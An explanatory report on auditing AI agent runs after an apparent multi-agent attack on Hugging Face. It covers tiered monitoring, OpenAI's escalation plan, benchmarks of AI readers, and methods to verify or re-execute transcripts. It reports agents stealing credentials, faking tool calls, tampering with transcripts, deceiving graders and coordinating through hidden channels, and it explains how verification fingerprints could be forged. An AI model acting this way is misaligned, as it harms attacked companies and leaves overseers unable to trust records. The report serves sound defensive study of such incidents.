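Suppose a company has 100,000 runs in a month, 100 of them bad. The automatic checks flag 80% of the bad runs, the AI reader flags 90% of the bad runs passed to it, and the human reviewers flag 95% of the bad runs passed to them. The three tiers also wrongly flag 2%, 5% and 2%, respectively, of the good runs they check. These figures and the costs below are invented.

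| Tier | Runs checked | Cost per run | Total cost | Bad runs passed on | Good runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 100,000 | $0.01 | $1,000 | 80 | 1,998 |
| AI reader | 2,078 | $3 | $6,234 | 72 | 100 |
| Human reviewers | 172 | $150 | $25,800 | 68 | 2 |
| Forensic team | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 | | |

The company confirms 68 of the 100 bad runs because the sensitivities multiply:

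0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.68

Together, the three tiers miss almost a third of the bad runs, although each tier's figure looks respectable on its own. The automatic checks miss 20, the AI reader 8 and the human reviewers 4. Perfect human reviewers would raise the number caught from 68 to only 72, while automatic checks with a sensitivity of 95% would raise it to 81. If the company reached that sensitivity by accepting twice as many false alarms from the automatic checks, the extra reading would cost about $23,000, mostly for human reviewers. It's usually better for the cheapest tier to flag too many runs than too few.

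Multiplying the sensitivities is exact only if each one describes the bad runs that reach that tier. If the company measured each tier separately on the same set of bad runs, the combined figure could be higher than 68%, because all three tiers may miss the same well-hidden runs. It can't exceed 80%, the sensitivity of the weakest tier.

Sending every run to the AI reader would let the company confirm about 85 bad runs, but it would cost about $1.06 million in total before any forensic work. Most of that would pay human reviewers to check about 5,000 false alarms. Each additional bad run would cost about $60,000 to find, compared with less than $500 for each one the tiers find. That may still be worth paying if every bad run could have harmed someone.

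The company sees only the 68 confirmed cases, so it doesn't know that there were 100 bad runs. The later tiers never receive the 20 that the automatic checks missed, so only a random sample of the unflagged runs can reveal them. There are 97,922 unflagged runs, so a sample of 500 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 13,600.

The company should also sample the 1,906 runs that the AI reader cleared, eight of which are bad. A sample of 300 has a 75% chance of including at least one bad run, so the AI reader's misses are much easier to find than those of the automatic checks.

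### OpenAI's monitoring and escalation plan

After the attack, OpenAI published a plan for a tiered monitoring system. The company had previously mainly monitored the reasoning of coding agents that its staff used, and paid less attention to research runs. It now wants to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine the model's reasoning, tool calls and longer sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar behavior.

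OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

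The two limits together allow about an hour between a monitor's flag and a pause. That would have been too slow in the worst phase of the attack. Agents first read secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and had posted working production credentials on their message board by 05:04. The plan depends on catching agents earlier, while they are doing less damage.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have done this, paging the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this claim in hindsight and has not published test results that would let outsiders check it. The claim is still plausible, because agents had reached the public internet on 8 July, three days before the breach. The monitoring could have missed everything for two days and still raised the alarm in time.

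OpenAI has somewhat more specific evidence for a related tool in its coding product, Codex. When an agent requests a tool call that needs special permission, another model reviews the call before it runs. In preliminary experiments on some transcripts of the attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either system, which matters because staff who receive many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

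The alert of 27 June is a reason to worry about the human tier too. After tracing the port sweep to a hacking test, OpenAI's responders found that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and to get into the network, but on-call staff let the test continue. Detection and investigation had both worked, so a better AI reader probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

The new rule would probably have led to a pause that day, because the alert was accurate and staff are now supposed to pause unless they can show that an alert is false. But they might have called it a false positive, reasoning that a hacking test is bound to produce suspicious traffic. OpenAI is still developing criteria for which behaviors require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and those criteria may matter more than the time limits.

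Hugging Face has also changed its alerting. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company says a serious signal will now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### How AI readers performed in the investigations

Hugging Face used AI systems both to notice the attack and to analyse it. A language model separated real signals from routine noise in the company's security data, and several of those signals combined exposed the break-in. AI agents then worked through the attack log to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days but gives no error rate, so its account is better evidence of speed than of accuracy.

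When commercial models' safety filters blocked this work, Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before an incident. An investigator who discovers the filters during an attack loses hours and may have to rely on a model nobody has tested for weaknesses.

METR is much more forthcoming about errors. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its AI readers made. But it had little choice about using AI readers, because many of its transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the average were 3 million, the whole set would contain about 3 billion words, and one person would need almost a hundred working years to read it. METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI readers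 in the time it had.

Some of these were plain mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR's staff didn't notice for some time. Another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them as real.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then asked another analysis agent to review the case. The second agent suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from fellow attackers on the message board.

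GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. It was the model in 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI supplied on METR's third visit, so it was reading the work of other copies of itself in those transcripts. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

AI readers are also an obvious target for deceptive agents, because they read text that those agents wrote. OpenAI found that models had tried to fool its automated graders, for instance by printing misleading text, but found little evidence that the models had tried to fool human reviewers.

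What an AI reader finds depends heavily on what it is asked to look for. METR's early search for deception missed the faked tool calls. After METR came across some examples, it searched specifically for transcript tampering, and follow-up work on the results found at least 96 successful cases. A search for deleted messages also found a way of communicating that the search for alternative channels had missed. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a behavior is absent, unless the auditor knows the search can detect that kind of behavior.

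### Tests of finding the faulty step

Researchers can measure how often an AI reader is right by using benchmarks, which are sets of transcripts in which people have already marked the errors. They can't measure this in real investigations, because nobody knows the full truth about the runs.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions that mostly required research on the web. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. A run may contain many mistakes, so the benchmark defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run and τₜ is the same run with the mistake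 at step t corrected, then the responsible step is the smallest t for which

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

For example, an agent opens the wrong web page at step 4 and copies a wrong number from it at step 6. Opening the right page would have led to the right number, so step 4 is responsible, even though the wrong number first appears at step 6.

The experts needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of the cases they marked. They settled these by discussion, but a reader who disagrees with a label may still be right. In 2025, the best results from AI readers were 53.5% accuracy for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

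Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The benchmark's short transcripts average 9 steps and its long ones average 29.

| Reader | Right step, short | Right step, long | Right agent, short | Right agent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
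| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. On the long ones, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single transcript, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. *CatchBench* (2026), with 126 transcripts, also couldn't clearly separate the best AI reader from seven others. The fall in accuracy from short to long transcripts is more informative, because it occurred in all five models. METR's transcripts were far longer than 29 steps, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them.

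Better search methods can help, as can better models. *FALAT* (2026) guides the search by identifying which steps depend on others. Its best version found the right step in 46.0% of the short transcripts and 29.1% of the long ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model it tested without this guidance.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the faulty step than they give in their answers. On the short transcripts, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified it 48% of the time. But the classifier was trained on labeled transcripts from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where in a run the labels usually fall.

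*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs in which agents typically failed by leaving something out. On one set of customer-service-style retail tasks, a rule that always named the last step as the decisive one, without reading anything, was right 96% of the time. The paper therefore measures how much better a reader does than the best of three such rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. Some of the AI readers' errors came from defining the decisive step differently. When the researchers told one reader that an omission counts from the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose, but it still did worse than the rule.

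In the other benchmark from 2025, *TRAIL*, an AI reader has to find more than one error per run and give the location and kind of each. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark 841 errors in 148 transcripts of web research and programming tasks. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both location and kind right in only 11% of cases.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* that GPT-5.4 reported errors much more accurately when it read less at once. When it read whole transcripts, it correctly identified both the location and the kind of 15% of the errors it reported on research tasks and 1% of those on programming tasks. When the researchers' software had it assess each operation separately, the figures rose to 62% and 64%. Nearly a quarter of the programming transcripts were also too long for the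 model to read whole.

The researchers work for Deepchecks, the company whose software they were testing. Their measure is generous because it counts only the errors that the reader reports. A reader that reported one real error and missed ten would score 100%, though an auditor cares at least as much about the ten it missed.

An AI reader can also miss problems when it reads a run in small pieces. In one run, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. Madvil and colleagues found that assessing each operation and reading the run as a whole both revealed the invented figures. Only assessing each operation revealed a badly written tool call, and only reading the whole run revealed the poor search and the agent's failure to change course after repeated errors. An auditor should probably have the AI reader do both.

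The benchmark scores are only a rough guide to how well an AI reader would do in an audit. On Who&When, the reader is told that the run failed, while in an audit it would have to work out whether anything went wrong. As far as anyone knows, the agents in these benchmarks also weren't trying to hide anything. But a reader that names step 12 when the fault was at step 11 gets no credit on the benchmark, even though it has led a human reviewer to the right part of the transcript.

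### Checking the AI reader

A company can measure its AI reader's sensitivity by planting runs it knows are bad. If the reader flags 45 of 50 planted runs, its sensitivity on such runs is about 90%, though the true figure could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. The company should plant good runs too, because a reader that flags most bad runs may also flag many good ones, as one did in the test by Dai and colleagues.

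METR doesn't report planting any bad runs. The closest it came in its investigation was testing its estimated times against known ones. Material for tests with planted runs is becoming easier to find, and *CatchBench* mentions a 2026 dataset of 12,326 transcripts with deliberately inserted errors. However, planted runs can test only for kinds of misbehavior somebody has thought of.

A second, independent reader can help find what the first one missed. During its second visit, METR had an analysis agent search about 285 transcripts for the writers of 15 messages about the attack, and it found three. OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts found six, so the first search had missed at least half of those present. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

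Two readers also allow a company to estimate how many bad runs both of them missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. If one reader finds a bad runs, the other finds b, and m are on both lists, the total is about

a × b / m

Suppose one reader finds 40 bad runs, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 48. Together the readers have found 46, so about two are still missing.

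The formula assumes that the two readers miss runs independently. Copies of the same model probably share many blind spots, which makes the estimate too low. METR's two analysis agents both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and both were too lenient about the malicious code. A model from another developer would be a better second reader. It could also read the transcripts without the agent's chain of thought, since Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when the chain of thought was left out.

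Human spot checks are the remaining safeguard, but they are difficult. METR's analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and short excerpts from the transcripts made little sense without their context. Staff often had to accept the agents' claims without checking them. Picking claims at random helps, because the examples an AI reader selects may be its strongest. If one claim in ten is wrong, a check of 20 random claims has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong claim. The human should also read the original steps before the AI reader's explanation, because reading the explanation first may lead them to adopt the AI reader's viewpoint.

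Spot checks of an AI reader's findings can correct false alarms. METR, for example, discarded some of the ten cases the AI reader had flagged because an agent seemed to have considered warning a human. To find cases the reader missed, someone would have to read transcripts it did not flag.

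## Can a run be repeated to check its record?

If the model still exists, an investigator can run it again on the recorded inputs, which is known as re-execution. How much they can learn from this depends on their aim.

| Aim | What must survive | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a recorded output came from the stated model and input | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the exact input with every tool result, the numerical precision and sampling settings, and ideally the random seed and software version | A good test of the text |
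| Fill a gap in a transcript | All of the above, plus the tool results from the gap or the state of the environment when it began | Usually only a guess |
| Learn why the agent acted | The weights, the transcript up to the action, and a realistic substitute for the agent's tools | A rate over many runs |

The minimum record for a tool call doesn't include the sampling settings or the seed. A company that wants to be able to re-execute runs should add them, and they take only a few bytes.

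### Why the same input can give a different output

A model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. Most of this software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting controls the amount of noise, and anyone who has the seed, the number that starts the random generator, can recreate the noise exactly. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the software always picks the token with the highest score.

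Even at temperature zero, repeated runs can produce different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models the same input 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different outputs.

The differences come from rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, and the score for the token "delete" is the sum of 5.00 and four small numbers, each 0.004. If the chip adds the small numbers to 5.00 one at a time, the result rounds back to 5.00 every time. If it adds them together first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 5.016 rounds to 5.02. If the token "archive" scores 5.01, the agent archives the file in the first case and deletes it in the second.

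Other people's requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the chip splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab identified this in September 2025 as the main reason repeated runs give different outputs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Some models send each token through only part of the network, and the other requests in the batch can also affect which part. An agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the transcript does not record.

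One changed token can change everything after it, because the model generates each token from the text before it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that single tokens rarely differ between runs while the preceding text is the same, and that most divergence follows the first mismatch. The effect is worse for agents, because a changed token can also change an action, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it, and the new action returns different tool results. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 500-token answer would come out the same 95% of the time, but a 100,000-token run would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts.

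### Making a model's output repeatable

One solution is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Programs that do this are called batch-invariant kernels, and they are slower because they can't adapt to the workload. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that SGLang, a widely used system for running models, reduced the overhead to about 34%. The overhead can be much higher for individual operations, and *CoRun* (2026) measured it at up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication.

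Newer systems are designed to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates text normally, then checks it and regenerates any part that differs from the reference result. Its overhead depends roughly on how much of the traffic needs repeatable output, so a company could reserve it for high-risk agents. *CoRun* pads batches to a standard shape, because most fast kernels give a token the same result at any position in batches of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch's size and layout the same across the runs it compares.

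A "deterministic mode" may not be fully deterministic. *Vosti* (2026) tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another common system, while varying the batch size, how the software divided long inputs, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Both modes produced mismatched scores. A company that relies on such a mode should test it by repeating the same request on a quiet server and a busy one. It also has to switch the mode on before an incident, and the investigator will need the same software and type of chip.

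### Testing whether the recorded text is plausible

An investigator can check a transcript without reproducing it exactly. The scores can shift without changing the chosen token, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) emphasises, so they contain more information than the text alone. Karvonen and colleagues use them in a test that tolerates small differences:

1. The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the whole recorded text, input and output together.
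2. For each position in the output, the model calculates its scores from the recorded text up to that point.
3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and adds it to the scores.
4. It measures how far the recorded token's total falls short of the highest total.
5. It caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with results from runs known to be honest.

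If ℓᵢ is the score of token i, gᵢ its noise, T the temperature and r the recorded token, the gap is

max(ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓᵣ + T × gᵣ)

where the maximum is over all tokens. With a temperature of 1, an invented example might look like this:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if this is the recorded token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 5.00 | 0.40 | 5.40 | 0 |
| archive | 5.01 | 0.38 | 5.39 | 0.01 |
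| keep | 2.10 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.40 |

The verifier would have picked "delete", but rounding could easily explain a record of "archive". A record of "keep" is suspicious. Somebody may have edited the transcript, or a different model may have written it.

A mismatch at one position doesn't affect the next, because the verifier continues from the recorded text. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. If the verifier had generated new text instead, with a 98% chance of matching at each token, it would have reproduced a 300-token answer only about 0.2% of the time. The test is also faster than generation because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once.

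Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three fairly small models. It reliably detected weights compressed from 16 bits to 4, a common way to cut costs, within 300 tokens. It needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a compressed cache (the model's store of earlier calculations). On the largest model, the standard version couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from two types of chip. It could when the verifier's hardware and software matched the original's, so the type of chip is worth recording too.

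The test can also reveal a fault that looks like a bad decision by the model. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the scores and picked one of the top candidates at random, and they could usually detect it. They cite a similar real bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If a fault like this made an agent write the wrong file path, an investigator who read only the transcript would probably blame the model.

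Without the seed, a verifier can still measure how unlikely the recorded tokens are on average. Detecting some changes, including compressed weights, takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens this way as with the seed. A dishonest operator can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

Other methods save a small amount of data while the model is running. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to its scores. Every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing all the activations from that layer would take 8,192 bytes per token in the smallest model tested. *TOPLOC* uses the largest values because rounding affects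 small ones more.

The verifier recalculates the activations from the recorded text and counts how many of the 128 have a clearly different size. It rejects the record if more than 38 do, or if the differences among the rest are too large. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, caused at least 67, and using a different model at least 125.

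Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. They set the limits after analysing the errors in honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence. The researchers expect small prompt changes or slight retraining to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculations.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a more compact fingerprint from random combinations of the activations. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. To detect a compressed cache almost perfectly, it needed 0.375 bytes per token, compared with 0.75 for TOPLOC. On the largest model with mismatched chips, it needed 30 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 54.

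| Method | Extra storage per token | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token test by Karvonen and colleagues | None, apart from the seed and settings | Needs thousands of tokens to detect small changes |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes | Can't show that the model chose the text |
| Compact fingerprint by Karvonen and colleagues | About 0.4 to 30 bytes | Can't show that the model chose the text |
| zkLLM, a mathematical proof of the calculation | 11 megabytes | Takes about 16 minutes per token |

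For a run that produces 3 million tokens, TOPLOC's fingerprints would total 24 megabytes. The proofs from zkLLM would total 33 terabytes and take more than 90 years to generate.

A dishonest operator could defeat both fingerprints by writing a false transcript, feeding it to the model and saving the activations. The fingerprint would be valid even though the model generated none of the text. The token test is harder to cheat, as long as the operator couldn't pick the seed afterwards. Giving the fingerprints to an outside party during the run would also help.

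A provider might also use the promised model only when it expects a check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before the auditor asks anything. The method detected every substitution tested on three models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters.

The tests by Karvonen, Ong and their colleagues require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol unless the developer gives them access. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tries to identify a model without the weights, by repeatedly asking for a single token and comparing how often each one appears. This is worth checking because, in an earlier study the paper cites, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible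 with the original weights. But such a test identifies the model a service runs today, which may not be the one that wrote a transcript in July.

### Why a verified text doesn't verify the actions

Tool results are part of the model's input, so all of these methods take them as given. When agents in the Hugging Face case faked the result of a command, the model received the fake result and responded to it, so a verifier would find the text entirely plausible. The test can also show that the model requested the deletion of a file, but not that the storage service deleted it.

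Repeating the actions is much harder than repeating the text. Websites change, credentials expire, and the files in a container may be gone. An investigator can feed recorded tool results back to the model, but only until the model makes a different tool call, which has no recorded result. To repeat a run from the Hugging Face attack faithfully, investigators would need the messages of hundreds of other agents, arriving at the right moments, and a copy of Hugging Face's systems from before the company repaired them.

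This also limits how well re-execution can fill gaps. If a transcript lacks steps 201 to 210, an investigator can restart the model from step 200, but they will get one possible continuation, not necessarily the original. They could recover the original text if the system was fully deterministic and the missing tool results survived elsewhere. With a saved hash of the lost text, they could also confirm the match. Otherwise, they should label the new steps as a reconstruction and keep them separate from the surviving record.

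Container resets in the Hugging Face case had a similar effect by accident. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. METR traced two of the 100 messages it sampled at random to an agent that had written them during a period lost to a reset. The agent later found the messages and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Restarting the model from the same point would have produced another version of the lost period, but METR would have had no way to know whether it matched the original.

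### Restarting a run to study motive

Repeating a run is more useful for studying why an agent acted than for checking the record of what it did. In July 2026, METR proposed that outside investigators be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and reproduce the behavior in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For deeper investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes.

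Investigators can create a similar situation by restarting the model many times from just before the harmful action, with and without a change to the text, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. The tool calls should go to a simulated system, because an agent that attacked a real company may do so again.

In the Hugging Face case, one agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An investigator could restart runs like this one with the other agents' messages removed, with a solvable task, or with both changes. If removing the messages had a large effect on whether the agent continued and changing the task had almost none, the other agents' influence would explain its decision better than the impossible task. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. An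 investigator could test whether this training contributed by restarting the runs with versions of the model from before and after it.

METR couldn't do any of this with the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. METR could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents, and they may have joined the attack for different reasons. METR's conclusions about motive therefore rest mostly on what the agents wrote and did.

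Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better during tests. Restarting from a genuine transcript reduces this problem because the model sees exactly what it saw the first time. But the simulated tool results that follow may reveal the test. A model that notices might hold back, or go further because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

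### What a rate shows about the original run

Suppose an agent attacks a real server, and in 100 restarts from just before the attack, it does so again 60 times. The attack was then neither a freak event nor inevitable from that point. When the investigator removes a message from another agent, only 5 of 100 restarts end in an attack. At most 5 of the original 60 would then have attacked anyway, so the message made the difference in at least 55 of them, or 92%. If r₁ is the rate with the message and r₀ the rate without it, this minimum share is

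(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The original run is one of those that attacked, so there is at least a 92% chance that it wouldn't have attacked without the message. This assumes that the restarts match the original conditions and that the measured rates are accurate. If the measured rate is 60% over 100 restarts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 45% to 35%, an investigator would need nearly 400 restarts under each condition.

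If the rate doesn't change, the minimum share is zero. The message may have had no effect, or it may have provoked some attacks and prevented as many others. Even a large change shows only that the message affected whether the agent attacked, not what the agent was trying to achieve.

The rate also depends on the step from which the run is repeated. If the rate is 1% from step 100, 2% from step 200 and 60% from step 210, the investigator should look closely at what the agent read and did between steps 200 and 210. An investigator who measured the rate only from step 210 would think the attack was likely, and one who measured it only from step 100 would think it was bad luck.

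Failing to reproduce an action is weak evidence that the record is false. In 150,000 runs, an action with a chance of 1 in 50,000 will happen about three times. An investigator who takes a run in which it happened and restarts it 100 times from the beginning will almost certainly not see it again. The token test is a much better way to check such a record because it starts from the recorded text.

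### Preserving the model as evidence

OpenAI had an understandable reason to lock away a model that had broken into real companies. Encryption also preserves the evidence, as long as somebody keeps the key. But OpenAI could probably have let METR restart the model on isolated machines, with simulated tools and no connection to the internet. This would have been slower than reading transcripts and might have taken far more than METR's six days on site.

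A legal hold after a serious incident should cover the model's weights, the software that ran it, the harness and the container images. It should also cover earlier versions from training, because METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs produced the behavior. Storage space is a poor reason to delete any of these. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 50 versions would need only 100 terabytes.

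A company that uses a model through an API can't preserve the weights itself. If its agents can do serious harm, it should ask the provider to agree in advance to keep each retired model version for at least as long as the company keeps its transcripts, and to run the checks if an incident occurs.
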